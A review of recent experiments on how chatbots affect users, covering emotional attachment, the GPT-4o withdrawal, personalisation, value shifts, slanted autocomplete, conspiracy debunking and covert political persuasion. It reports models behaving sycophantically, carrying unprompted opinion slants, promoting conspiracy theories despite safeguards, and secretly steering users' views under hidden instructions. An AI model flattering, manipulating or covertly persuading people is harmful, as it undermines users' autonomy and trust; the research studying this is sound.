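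Participants earned £12 an hour to keep talking to a chatbot they had not chosen. Outside a trial, someone who found a cold chatbot dull would probably stop using it before they had time to grow to like it. Payment may also have kept people talking to friendly versions they had tired of. The trials used one model, much smaller than the leading ones, and most of the average effects were only a few points out of 100. Sadness at parting is also an imperfect sign of attachment, because people can be sad when something they enjoy ends, such as a holiday, even if they don't depend on it. Someone who does depend on chatbots may feel no sadness at losing one if they can easily replace it.

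### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users with no transition period, according to Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025). Many people had chosen GPT-4o and used it for months, and protests began within hours. The next day Altman said that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did, according to a statement Willison reproduced. Altman later wrote that people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that removing them suddenly had been a mistake, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

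Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 percent described relying on it for work, and some did both. One user didn't care whether the new model was smarter, because "A lot of smart people are assholes." Lai also found that posts about being forced to switch were more likely to mention users' rights, and argues that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. This is plausible, but the measure is somewhat circular, because complaining about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right to it.

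Reactions also differed between languages. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined 150 posts from 8 and 9 August and found more sorrow in the Japanese posts and more anger in the English ones.

These posts show that some people felt a real loss, but not how many. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are likely to be the most upset. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts that at roughly 100,000 people. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so if the percentage refers to all users, it understates the model's popularity among those who could select it. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT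 Model*, reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o.

BBC News' *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026) describes Rae, who turned to ChatGPT for advice on diet and skincare after a difficult divorce. She was not looking for a companion, but she fell in love with the chatbot, which she called Barry, and learned that she would lose him on the eve of Valentine's Day. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people also became more attached to chatbots they had not sought out, and they were saddest when they were about to lose them.

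Users said that GPT-4o's successors lacked its warmth. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint and concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. If that is right, users may have missed GPT-4o's familiar manner, or something else that they described as empathy. OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's style directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with improved personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Some users acquired a taste for warmth from one model, and through the training loop their complaints helped make its successors warmer for everyone.

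### Emotional support that people did not choose

Earlier studies often found that people rate short supportive messages from an AI above those from a human. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments to test whether such support helps whoever receives it. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, told people which kind they had, and let them chat by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the final analysis covered 944 people.

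People who wanted the AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a human did. People who got the AI but had wanted a human gave about the same ratings as people who talked to a human, except that they were somewhat more satisfied. The AI's messages to both groups scored equally on an automatic rating of empathy, so the difference probably lay in how people received them.

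The researchers randomised which partner people talked to, but not which partner they preferred. People who choose an AI may like chatbots more, so the result may show who benefits rather than that having a choice makes support work better. The human partners were strangers rather than friends, and people rated the conversation, but nobody checked whether they felt better the next day.

Before the chat, about 68 percent of those who went on to talk to the AI preferred an AI, as did about 62 percent of those who went on to talk to a human. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of the first group and 45.5 percent of the second said they would choose an AI next time. Talking to the AI therefore raised its share by only two or three points, while talking to a stranger lowered it by about 17. The two questions differed slightly in wording, but the larger change seems to have been among people who tried a human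 partner and found them less judgmental than they feared. Shi and colleagues instead take the gap between the groups after the chat as evidence that using an AI for support makes people want to use it again, whether or not they chose it.

Shi and colleagues found better evidence for a shift toward AI when they reanalysed data from the 981 people in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Over 28 days, the share willing to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 percent among those assigned personal topics, and from 24.9 to 34.4 percent among those who could talk about anything. It did not rise among those assigned non-personal topics. Willingness to discuss personal issues with a human fell by 10.3 points in the personal group and 1.5 points in the non-personal group.

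However, 31.6 percent of the personal group would have chosen an AI at the start, compared with 20.2 percent of the non-personal group. With about 327 people in each group, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Perhaps people who disliked telling a chatbot about their lives quit the personal group, leaving those who were more open to it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, but that can't fully correct for differences in who stayed. Participants also only stated their preferences, and nobody recorded whom they turned to when they had a problem.

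### Memory and personal details

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot affects people more strongly when it has more information about them. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version remembered previous conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality, and a third had no information about the person.

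Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness grew from day to day at about the same rate in all three groups, as did ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness. The groups also described their conversations as equally intimate. Memory may have had a small effect on what people disclosed, because the number of personal details they revealed in the transcripts rose slightly faster with the version that had a memory.

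Personalisation at first made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice, even with the memory version on the first day, when it had no stored information to use. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both personalised versions had instructions to tailor their replies, and those instructions may have put people off. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and fastest in the group with profiles.

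Kirk and colleagues had found much the same over four weeks. Their participants scored the chatbot with a memory at 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember them, against 33.0 for the one without, but memory had no effect on how engaging they found it or on their health. It did make them slightly more likely to see the chatbot as a friend and to say that AI seems conscious. Friendliness also made chatbots without a memory seem to remember people better, with friendly versions scoring 13.2 points higher than cold ones.

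Neither trial shows that personalisation is harmless. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user can make a model more sycophantic, and people may not feel any closer to such a chatbot. Both trials also supplied only short summaries, far less than a chatbot could learn from someone's email or from years of conversation.

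## Shifts in values and opinions during ordinary help

People often use a chatbot to think through a decision, talk about an issue or finish a paragraph, without wanting it to change their minds. Experiments published between 2023 and 2026 found that such help can shift people's values and opinions, even when nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them. The shifts were mostly modest, and in one experiment the effect had disappeared by the next task.

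### Three dilemmas and a thinking partner

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, a person must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner likes living. In another, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours away, although he pays half the family's rent and does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability. In each dilemma, someone's own ambitions conflict with obligations to others, and a sensible adviser could take either side.

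Participants saw the dilemmas one at a time, in varying order. For each, they wrote at least 30 words of advice and then answered a questionnaire about their own values. They had no AI for the first and last dilemmas. Before advising on the second, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The model had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and never say what to recommend. The instructions didn't mention any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words, merged from the three models' answers, which restated the considerations in the dilemma without adding new ones.

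In the questionnaire, participants read descriptions of various people and rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Rahman and colleagues averaged the ratings for personal values, such as achievement and independence, and subtracted the average for social values, such as tradition and concern for others. Someone who averages 4.0 on personal values and 4.4 on social values scores −0.4. Taking the difference removes the effect of some people rating everything highly.

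All four groups' scores started slightly on the social side, between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second dilemma, scores had risen more among people who used a chatbot than among those who read the text, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). These differences came mostly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Ratings for concern for others hardly fell.

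After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences from the reading group were close to zero. About a third of the narrowing came from a rise in the reading group's score, so the people who chatted were still slightly above their starting point. Rahman and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Teng and colleagues, in which five-minute chats with a chatbot told to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks.

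The agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers compared all of them with the same 50 readers. If those readers happened to score low after the second dilemma, all three effects would look too large. Chatting also took almost four minutes longer than reading, and people who spend longer on a career dilemma may think more about careers even without a chatbot. The researchers also didn't score which side the advice took, so the shift in values may not have changed what anyone recommended.

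### Ten minutes of talk about feminism

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). About three quarters then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. One version of the chatbot had no assigned position. Another was instructed to maintain, as long as it was tenable, that feminism had not gone far enough, and a third that it had gone too far. None was instructed to persuade. The control group recorded a short statement of their views, so that they too had put their opinion into words. Everyone then answered the question again.

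| | "Not far enough" | No position | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift compared with the control group | −0.96 | −0.37 | +0.38 |
| Conversations in which the chatbot offered new evidence | 98% | 73% | 88% |
| Conversations in which it addressed the user's own reasons | 84.8% | 74.4% | 51.8% |
| Conversations coded as sycophantic | 87.4% | 98.2% | 86.9% |

Even without an assigned position, GPT-4o moved people towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough. Frantzi and colleagues infer that the model already leaned that way, so the "not far enough" instruction reinforced its lean while the "too far" instruction had to overcome it. Their figures fit this well. Compared with the version that had no position, the "not far enough" version moved people a further 0.59 points, and the "too far" version moved them 0.75 points the other way. The two instructions were therefore about equally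 powerful, and the model's default lean can account for the difference in size between the overall shifts of −0.96 and +0.38.

The model also argued less well for the position it leaned against. When it defended the "too far" position, it hedged in 89 percent of conversations and changed the subject in 55 percent, both much more often than the other versions. It addressed the reasons given by 92 percent of the users who agreed with it but only about 25 percent of those who disagreed. Another AI model coded these transcripts, and its codes matched a researcher's about 92 percent of the time in a test of only 19 conversations.

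Other explanations are possible. There may be fewer widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far, whichever way the model leans. People may also hesitate to give an answer that sounds hostile to women's equality just after discussing the subject. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, which an experiment with one topic and one model can't rule out.

Sycophancy had no detectable link with how much people changed their opinions, although people enjoyed sycophantic conversations more and found them more persuasive. This is weak evidence that flattery doesn't persuade, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy and the margin of error was about half a point either way, larger than the effect of the version with no position. Participants rated the three versions about equally persuasive, so their impressions were a poor guide to their own reactions.

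### Autocomplete with a slant

In an older experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others saw text suggested by GPT-3, a forerunner of the models in ChatGPT, whenever they paused for about a second and a half, and could accept it word by word. Hidden instructions made the model argue to half of these writers that social media was good, and to the other half that it was bad.

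Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in any given sentence. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The effects on opinion were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. People wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any suggested text, so they had not simply accepted whatever appeared. Only 10 percent of those who shared the assistant's view, and 30 percent of those who didn't, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

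In March 2026, the same group published a larger study in Science Advances, with more than 2,500 people and more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who did not. The shift also appeared among writers who accepted none of the suggestions. These writers were not a random group, but that probably makes the result stronger, because people who disagreed with the assistant in the 2023 experiment accepted less of its text. Those who accepted nothing should therefore have started further from its position than average.

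Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on both studies, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that the team warned people before or after writing that the AI was biased, but "nothing helped", perhaps partly because a general warning doesn't show which sentences are slanted. About three quarters of the people who had received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

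An assistant's slant does not always carry over to the writer. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes the evidence on bias in co-writing as mixed and cites Baumler and Daumé, who found that stories kept their stereotypes even when the assistant suggested words that went against them. Those suggestions were single words, which give a writer much less to think about than a complete argument for abolishing the death penalty.

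### Considerations, wording and defending one's own text

A chatbot may influence people by changing which considerations they think about. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant, replaying the session to them as they talked. Many had started judging the first suggestion before they had worked out what they wanted to write. One said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Writers who rejected a suggestion sometimes argued against it, so it still determined what they wrote about. The participants felt in control throughout because they could always delete the text.

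Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. The original researchers had assigned the assistants at random, so this is good evidence that suggestions change what people write about. Bhat and colleagues found that people wrote more about a topic the more suggestions they had seen on it, even counting only the words they wrote themselves. This is less convincing because the assistant continues whatever the writer has begun, so someone who starts a sentence about bullying will get suggestions about bullying.

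However, Rahman and colleagues report that in the 2026 study of slanted assistants, interactive suggestions moved attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as static text. Considerations therefore can't be the whole explanation, and something about receiving the suggestions while writing must have added to their effect.

Borrowed wording probably did not cause the shifts. In the experiment on values, people's advice shared more words with their own chat than with someone else's chat about the same dilemma with the same model, but those who borrowed more words did not shift more. Writers who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions also moved towards its position, though they may have repeated its points in their own words.

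Another possibility is that people come to believe what they have written, because they feel they must defend it or because they infer their opinion from their own behaviour. Jakesch and colleagues think something like this played a part, because persuasive new information would have changed the posts gradually, whereas the slant was present from the first sentence. This argument isn't decisive, since a suggestion can supply a new point halfway through the first sentence.

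The other experiments limit this explanation but don't rule it out. Everyone in the study of values wrote advice, so writing alone can't explain why only those who chatted shifted. But they answered the questionnaire after writing, so the chat may have changed their advice, and writing that advice may have changed their answers. In the voice study, people shifted without writing anything, though they stated opinions aloud. To separate the explanations, researchers could show some people suggestions as they begin to write and ask for their opinion before they finish a sentence.

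### Small shifts among very many people

Naaman told Science News that to change the result of an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". This may be true of a very close election, but a changed answer on a questionnaire minutes after writing an essay does not show that someone would vote differently. Whether small shifts add up depends largely on whether they point the same way and how long they last.

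Human advisers have slants too, but these partly cancel out. If 100 advisers have slants of similar size in random directions, their average slant will typically be about a tenth of a single adviser's. If one model advises all their clients, its slant isn't reduced by averaging. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) estimates that hundreds of millions of people draft or refine text with AI, and most of them rely on a few companies' models. Using several models would help only if their slants differed, and the three that Rahman and colleagues tested all moved values in the same direction.

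*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that a chatbot's persuasive techniques depended much more on the model and the topic than on the user's conversational style. People who use the same model for the same kind of problem may therefore be influenced in much the same way, even if their conversations look quite different.

A brief shift can have lasting consequences if someone makes a decision before it fades. A person who accepts a job at the end of a chat still has the job when their priorities return to normal. For opinions that people act on much later, the effect depends on how much of each shift remains when the next one arrives. Suppose every conversation moves someone s points in the same direction, and a fraction f of the accumulated shift remains until the next conversation. The total after each conversation then approaches s/(1 − f), which is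 s if nothing remains, 2s if half remains, and 10s if nine tenths remains.

Frantzi and colleagues think daily use could have a substantial cumulative effect, but they measured opinions only once after the conversation, as did Jakesch and colleagues. Rahman and colleagues measured again after one more task and found almost no difference left, which suggests that f is low for values.

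## Conversations meant to change a belief: conspiracy theories and politics

When a chatbot is instructed to change someone's mind, the direction of the effect is usually easy to predict, but the size is harder. A short conversation shifted the beliefs of people who believe conspiracy theories a good deal, although influential theories implied that facts would hardly move them. In a study that ran eight weeks of covert political argument, 40 percent of participants never encountered it, while the researchers had expected nearly all of them to.

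### Facts against a conspiracy theory

Many psychologists think people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet a need, such as the need to feel certain or unique. If so, evidence should do little to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier corrections failed because they were too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and a standard rebuttal may not address the evidence that convinced them.

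The researchers asked Americans to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, and the person rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Those who gave a rating above 50 then had a three-round conversation with the model, lasting about eight minutes. For some of them, the model tried to refute the theory, starting from the reasons they had given, while the control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

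In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more in the chatbot group than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. In the first, 27 percent of the people who had argued with the chatbot ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The chatbot group's belief stayed almost the same ten days and two months later. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world. Average belief in a list of 15 well-known conspiracy theories also fell, by 3 points.

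These figures come from the original paper, which was later corrected. In June 2026 Science published *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September cover 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and still show that belief fell by about 20 percent and that the drop lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

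A conversation offers attention and courtesy as well as facts, and any of these might have changed people's minds. *Just the Facts* compared several versions of the dialogue, and only the one that tried to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument clearly differed from the standard one. A version that wasn't instructed to persuade but could still supply relevant facts lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. The information in the replies seems to matter more than the instruction to persuade, which is consistent with people's beliefs shifting even when they only want ordinary help.

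### Theories a few days old

If chatbots weaken conspiracy beliefs mainly by presenting facts, they should be less effective soon after an event, when few facts are known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this within days of two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 472 people who held conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 who did about the second. Some discussed their theory with a chatbot, some read a list of the known facts, and the rest chatted about an unrelated topic.

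Compared with the irrelevant chat, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 points after the Kirk shooting. These effects are about half the size of those in the 2024 experiments, which used the same 0 to 100 scale. The effect was only about one point smaller when the conversation was compared with the list of facts. This implies that the list itself lowered belief by only about one point, so people needed more than access to the information.

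Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump, and the model relied less on evidence than it did with older theories. Instead, it asked more open questions and advised people to be cautious while so little was certain. These conversations made people doubt their theories but did not increase their trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there wasn't yet a clear one. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the model argued much as it did about older theories, but the effect was hardly larger. A shortage of facts may therefore not be the main reason both effects were smaller than in the 2024 study.

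A second attempt on Trump's life came two months after the first. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden from most people, compared with those who had not. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, but not for the original Trump experiment. In the Kirk follow-up, they found no significant effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan, though general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

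### The same method in reverse

True claims have more good evidence behind them, so a chatbot might argue better for them than for false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They randomly assigned people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and so could move either way, to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it.

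In the first of their four experiments, with 1,092 people, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points after arguments for it and fell by 12.1 points after arguments against it. The sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly. Standard safeguards did not prevent the rise. These figures compare belief before and after the conversation, without a control group, whereas the 2024 figures are differences from a control group. This difference in method probably matters little, since people in earlier control groups had barely changed their minds.

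Large changes in belief were more common after debunking than after promotion, a difference the averages don't show. Debunking moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, while promoting the theory moved only 7 percent that far. Those 16 percent must have contributed at least 6.4 points to the average fall of 12.1. Promotion more often produced small changes and left many people thinking the theory might have some truth to it.

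Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. The scale could also explain part of the difference. A participant who started at the average of 55 would have had to reach 95 to rise by 40 points, but would only have had to drop to 15 to fall by 40.

An exploratory analysis found that both kinds of conversation also shifted belief in theories that the person and the chatbot had not discussed, in the same direction as the main effect. People also thought better of the chatbot that misled them, perhaps because it had agreed that a theory they found half believable was right. They rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking chatbot's, and no more biased. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 after debunking.

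The researchers then used a second conversation to correct the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately and included a disclosure that the chatbot had misled people. Few people who pick up a false belief from a chatbot outside the experiment will get such a correction.

Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments also partly prevented it from raising belief in the theories. Promotion raised belief by 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the others, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive true statements and leaving out the context. In a later experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly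 argued against the theories even when instructed to support them, and belief fell by 14 points.

That experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. Among people who talked to the three models that raised belief, the proportion who would post in favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, which could be due to chance. People seem more careful about what they tell others than about what they come to suspect, although nobody in the experiment published a post.

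### More persuasive and less accurate

In the largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

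Giving the model personal information so it could tailor its arguments to each person, which many people fear will make chatbots persuasive, added only 0.4 points on average. Training a model with ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points. Instructions mattered more: a model simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

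The persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent of them were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. This version, probably the one OpenAI went back to after withdrawing its April update, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

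The false claims seem to be a by-product of the effort to say more rather than the cause of the persuasion, perhaps because a model that must keep producing factual claims runs out of true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the study, conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

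The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive methods would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent. In the conspiracy experiments, though, instructing the chatbot to be accurate did not make its debunking detectably weaker. Accuracy may reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness only slightly when the facts support its case, and much more when they don't.

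Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions remained after a month. The effect of the conspiracy dialogues did not detectably fade over two months. People may return to their earlier opinions on policy more easily than to a specific claim they have seen refuted, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

### Arguments that weaken or harden a view

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to either strengthen or weaken 1,968 people's stated views on issues such as housing and immigration. Its attempts to weaken views made people less confident in them for up to 21 days, but its attempts to strengthen views had no detectable effect.

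This doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments on quarrels by Cheng and colleagues, in which an affirming chatbot left people feeling more in the right than a disapproving one did. Those experiments had no neutral group, so the disapproving chatbot could have caused most of the difference by making people feel less in the right. The earlier result may also apply mainly to views that people already hold firmly, since people who are unsure, like those in the conspiracy experiments, can become more convinced.

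Persuasion can also move people away from the position being argued for, which psychologists call a backfire effect. Large studies of factual corrections have found it to be rare. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for it in arguments based on values. They had 336 Americans rate their support for defence spending on an eight-point scale before and after talking to a chatbot. One version of the chatbot argued for less spending, one argued for more, and one stayed neutral. Both persuasive versions used accurate information and appealed to financial prudence.

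There is little reason to think the chatbots' arguments pushed people in the opposite direction. About a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts ended up wanting more spending, which the researchers interpret as people hardening against a view that offended their values. But a quarter of the conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot also ended up wanting more. With 35 people in each group, that is 12 people against 9, a difference that could easily be chance. Among liberals, 11 percent ended up wanting less spending after talking to the chatbot that favoured more, compared with 13 percent after a neutral chat. Some individuals may well have reacted against the arguments, and a few spent the conversation complaining about immigration or the Biden administration.

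A larger study, *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. Chatbots challenged 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Arguments tailored to people's values reduced their confidence in these claims about as much as arguments tailored to their information, and the firmest believers lost the most confidence. They also had the most to lose, but if opposition reliably hardened people's beliefs, this group should have shown that effect.

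### Moral judgements two weeks later

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then talked about four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their judgement, and had neutral conversations about four others.

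When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 at the later measurement, though this comparison included only 26 people. The changes over those two weeks were not statistically significant. Ratings of the other four acts stayed about the same. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing and likeable, which the researchers take as a sign that nobody noticed the attempt to persuade them.

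The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. Regression to the mean would move extreme ratings the same way. The average rating in the neutral conversations would not show this, because it began near the midpoint and high ratings moving down would cancel out low ones moving up. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this explanation, but their result would be more convincing if the chatbot had sometimes argued for a more extreme judgement.

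The effect on how severely people would punish the offenders was small and inconsistent. For example, after the arguments for strictness, punishment ratings were higher only at the follow-up. Someone who calls an act more immoral will not necessarily treat the person who did it more harshly.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. Outside a laboratory, a chatbot designed to influence someone's politics would have to wait for a suitable moment in the conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other features of commercial products to find out how much difference this makes.

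Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 registered American voters to groups after about four weeks of ordinary chatbot use. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to every person with no conditions attached. It was to raise the subject briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

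The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up easily when people talk about jobs or money. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The team then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which nearly doubled that share. By the end, basic income had come up in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

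Velez and colleagues measured opinions with three questions on five-point scales. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the combined score 0.034 standard deviations (about 0.05 points) towards the chatbot's side. The margin of error just reached zero, so the effect was statistically significant only in a test for a shift in that direction. The single open conversation moved the score by 0.36 standard deviations (0.49 points). When the researchers treated the question about a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote, the open conversation changed the result by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

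Seven weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the covert effect was building up, so any small shifts apparently faded or were too rare to accumulate.

Users of the covert version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, by 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. The campaign lowered users' opinions of the chatbot more than it changed their opinions of basic income.

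### Why one open conversation did more

Standard deviations can make comparisons between studies misleading when participants' starting views vary more in one study than in another. Everyone in the 2024 conspiracy experiments started above 50, so their scores were close together, and a fall of 12.3 points was 0.79 standard deviations. Views on basic income ranged from strong support to strong opposition, so a similar shift was only 0.36 standard deviations. The table therefore gives each shift as a share of the full scale.

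| Conversation | What people rated | When | Shift, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debunking, 2024 experiments | Belief in their own theory, 0 to 100 | Immediately | 17% and 12% |
| Debunking, recent shootings | Belief in their own theory, 0 to 100 | Immediately | 7% in both |
| Moral argument for leniency | Immorality of an act, 1 to 9 | Immediately; two weeks later | 6%; 8% |
| Moral argument for strictness | Immorality of an act, 1 to 9 | Immediately; two weeks later | 16%; 19% |
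| Open argument on basic income | Three policy questions, 1 to 5 | Immediately | 12% |
| Covert argument on basic income | Three policy questions, 1 to 5 | After eight weeks | 1% |

The moral figures are changes from the first rating, and the others are differences from a control group. By this measure, the open conversation about basic income had about as large an effect as the second debunking experiment of 2024, while the covert campaign's effect stands out from the rest.

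The platform's two models were persuasive enough to change views in a separate experiment with open conversations, where they moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. Before the covert campaign began, Velez and colleagues had also paid participants to discuss social media with the platform's chatbot, which was secretly instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Those participants' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion can therefore work when the conversation is about the subject itself, as it was in the moral experiment.

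Lack of exposure explains part of the gap. Being in the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the assigned argument at least once. If the campaign affected only the people it exposed to the argument, its effect on them was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or roughly 0.07 standard deviations. That is twice the overall effect but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

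Repeating the argument more often in the same way would probably not have closed the rest of the gap. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give for the argument. The third with the most predicted openings heard it 1.9 times on average, and the third with the fewest heard it 0.8 times, but the first group's opinions moved no further.

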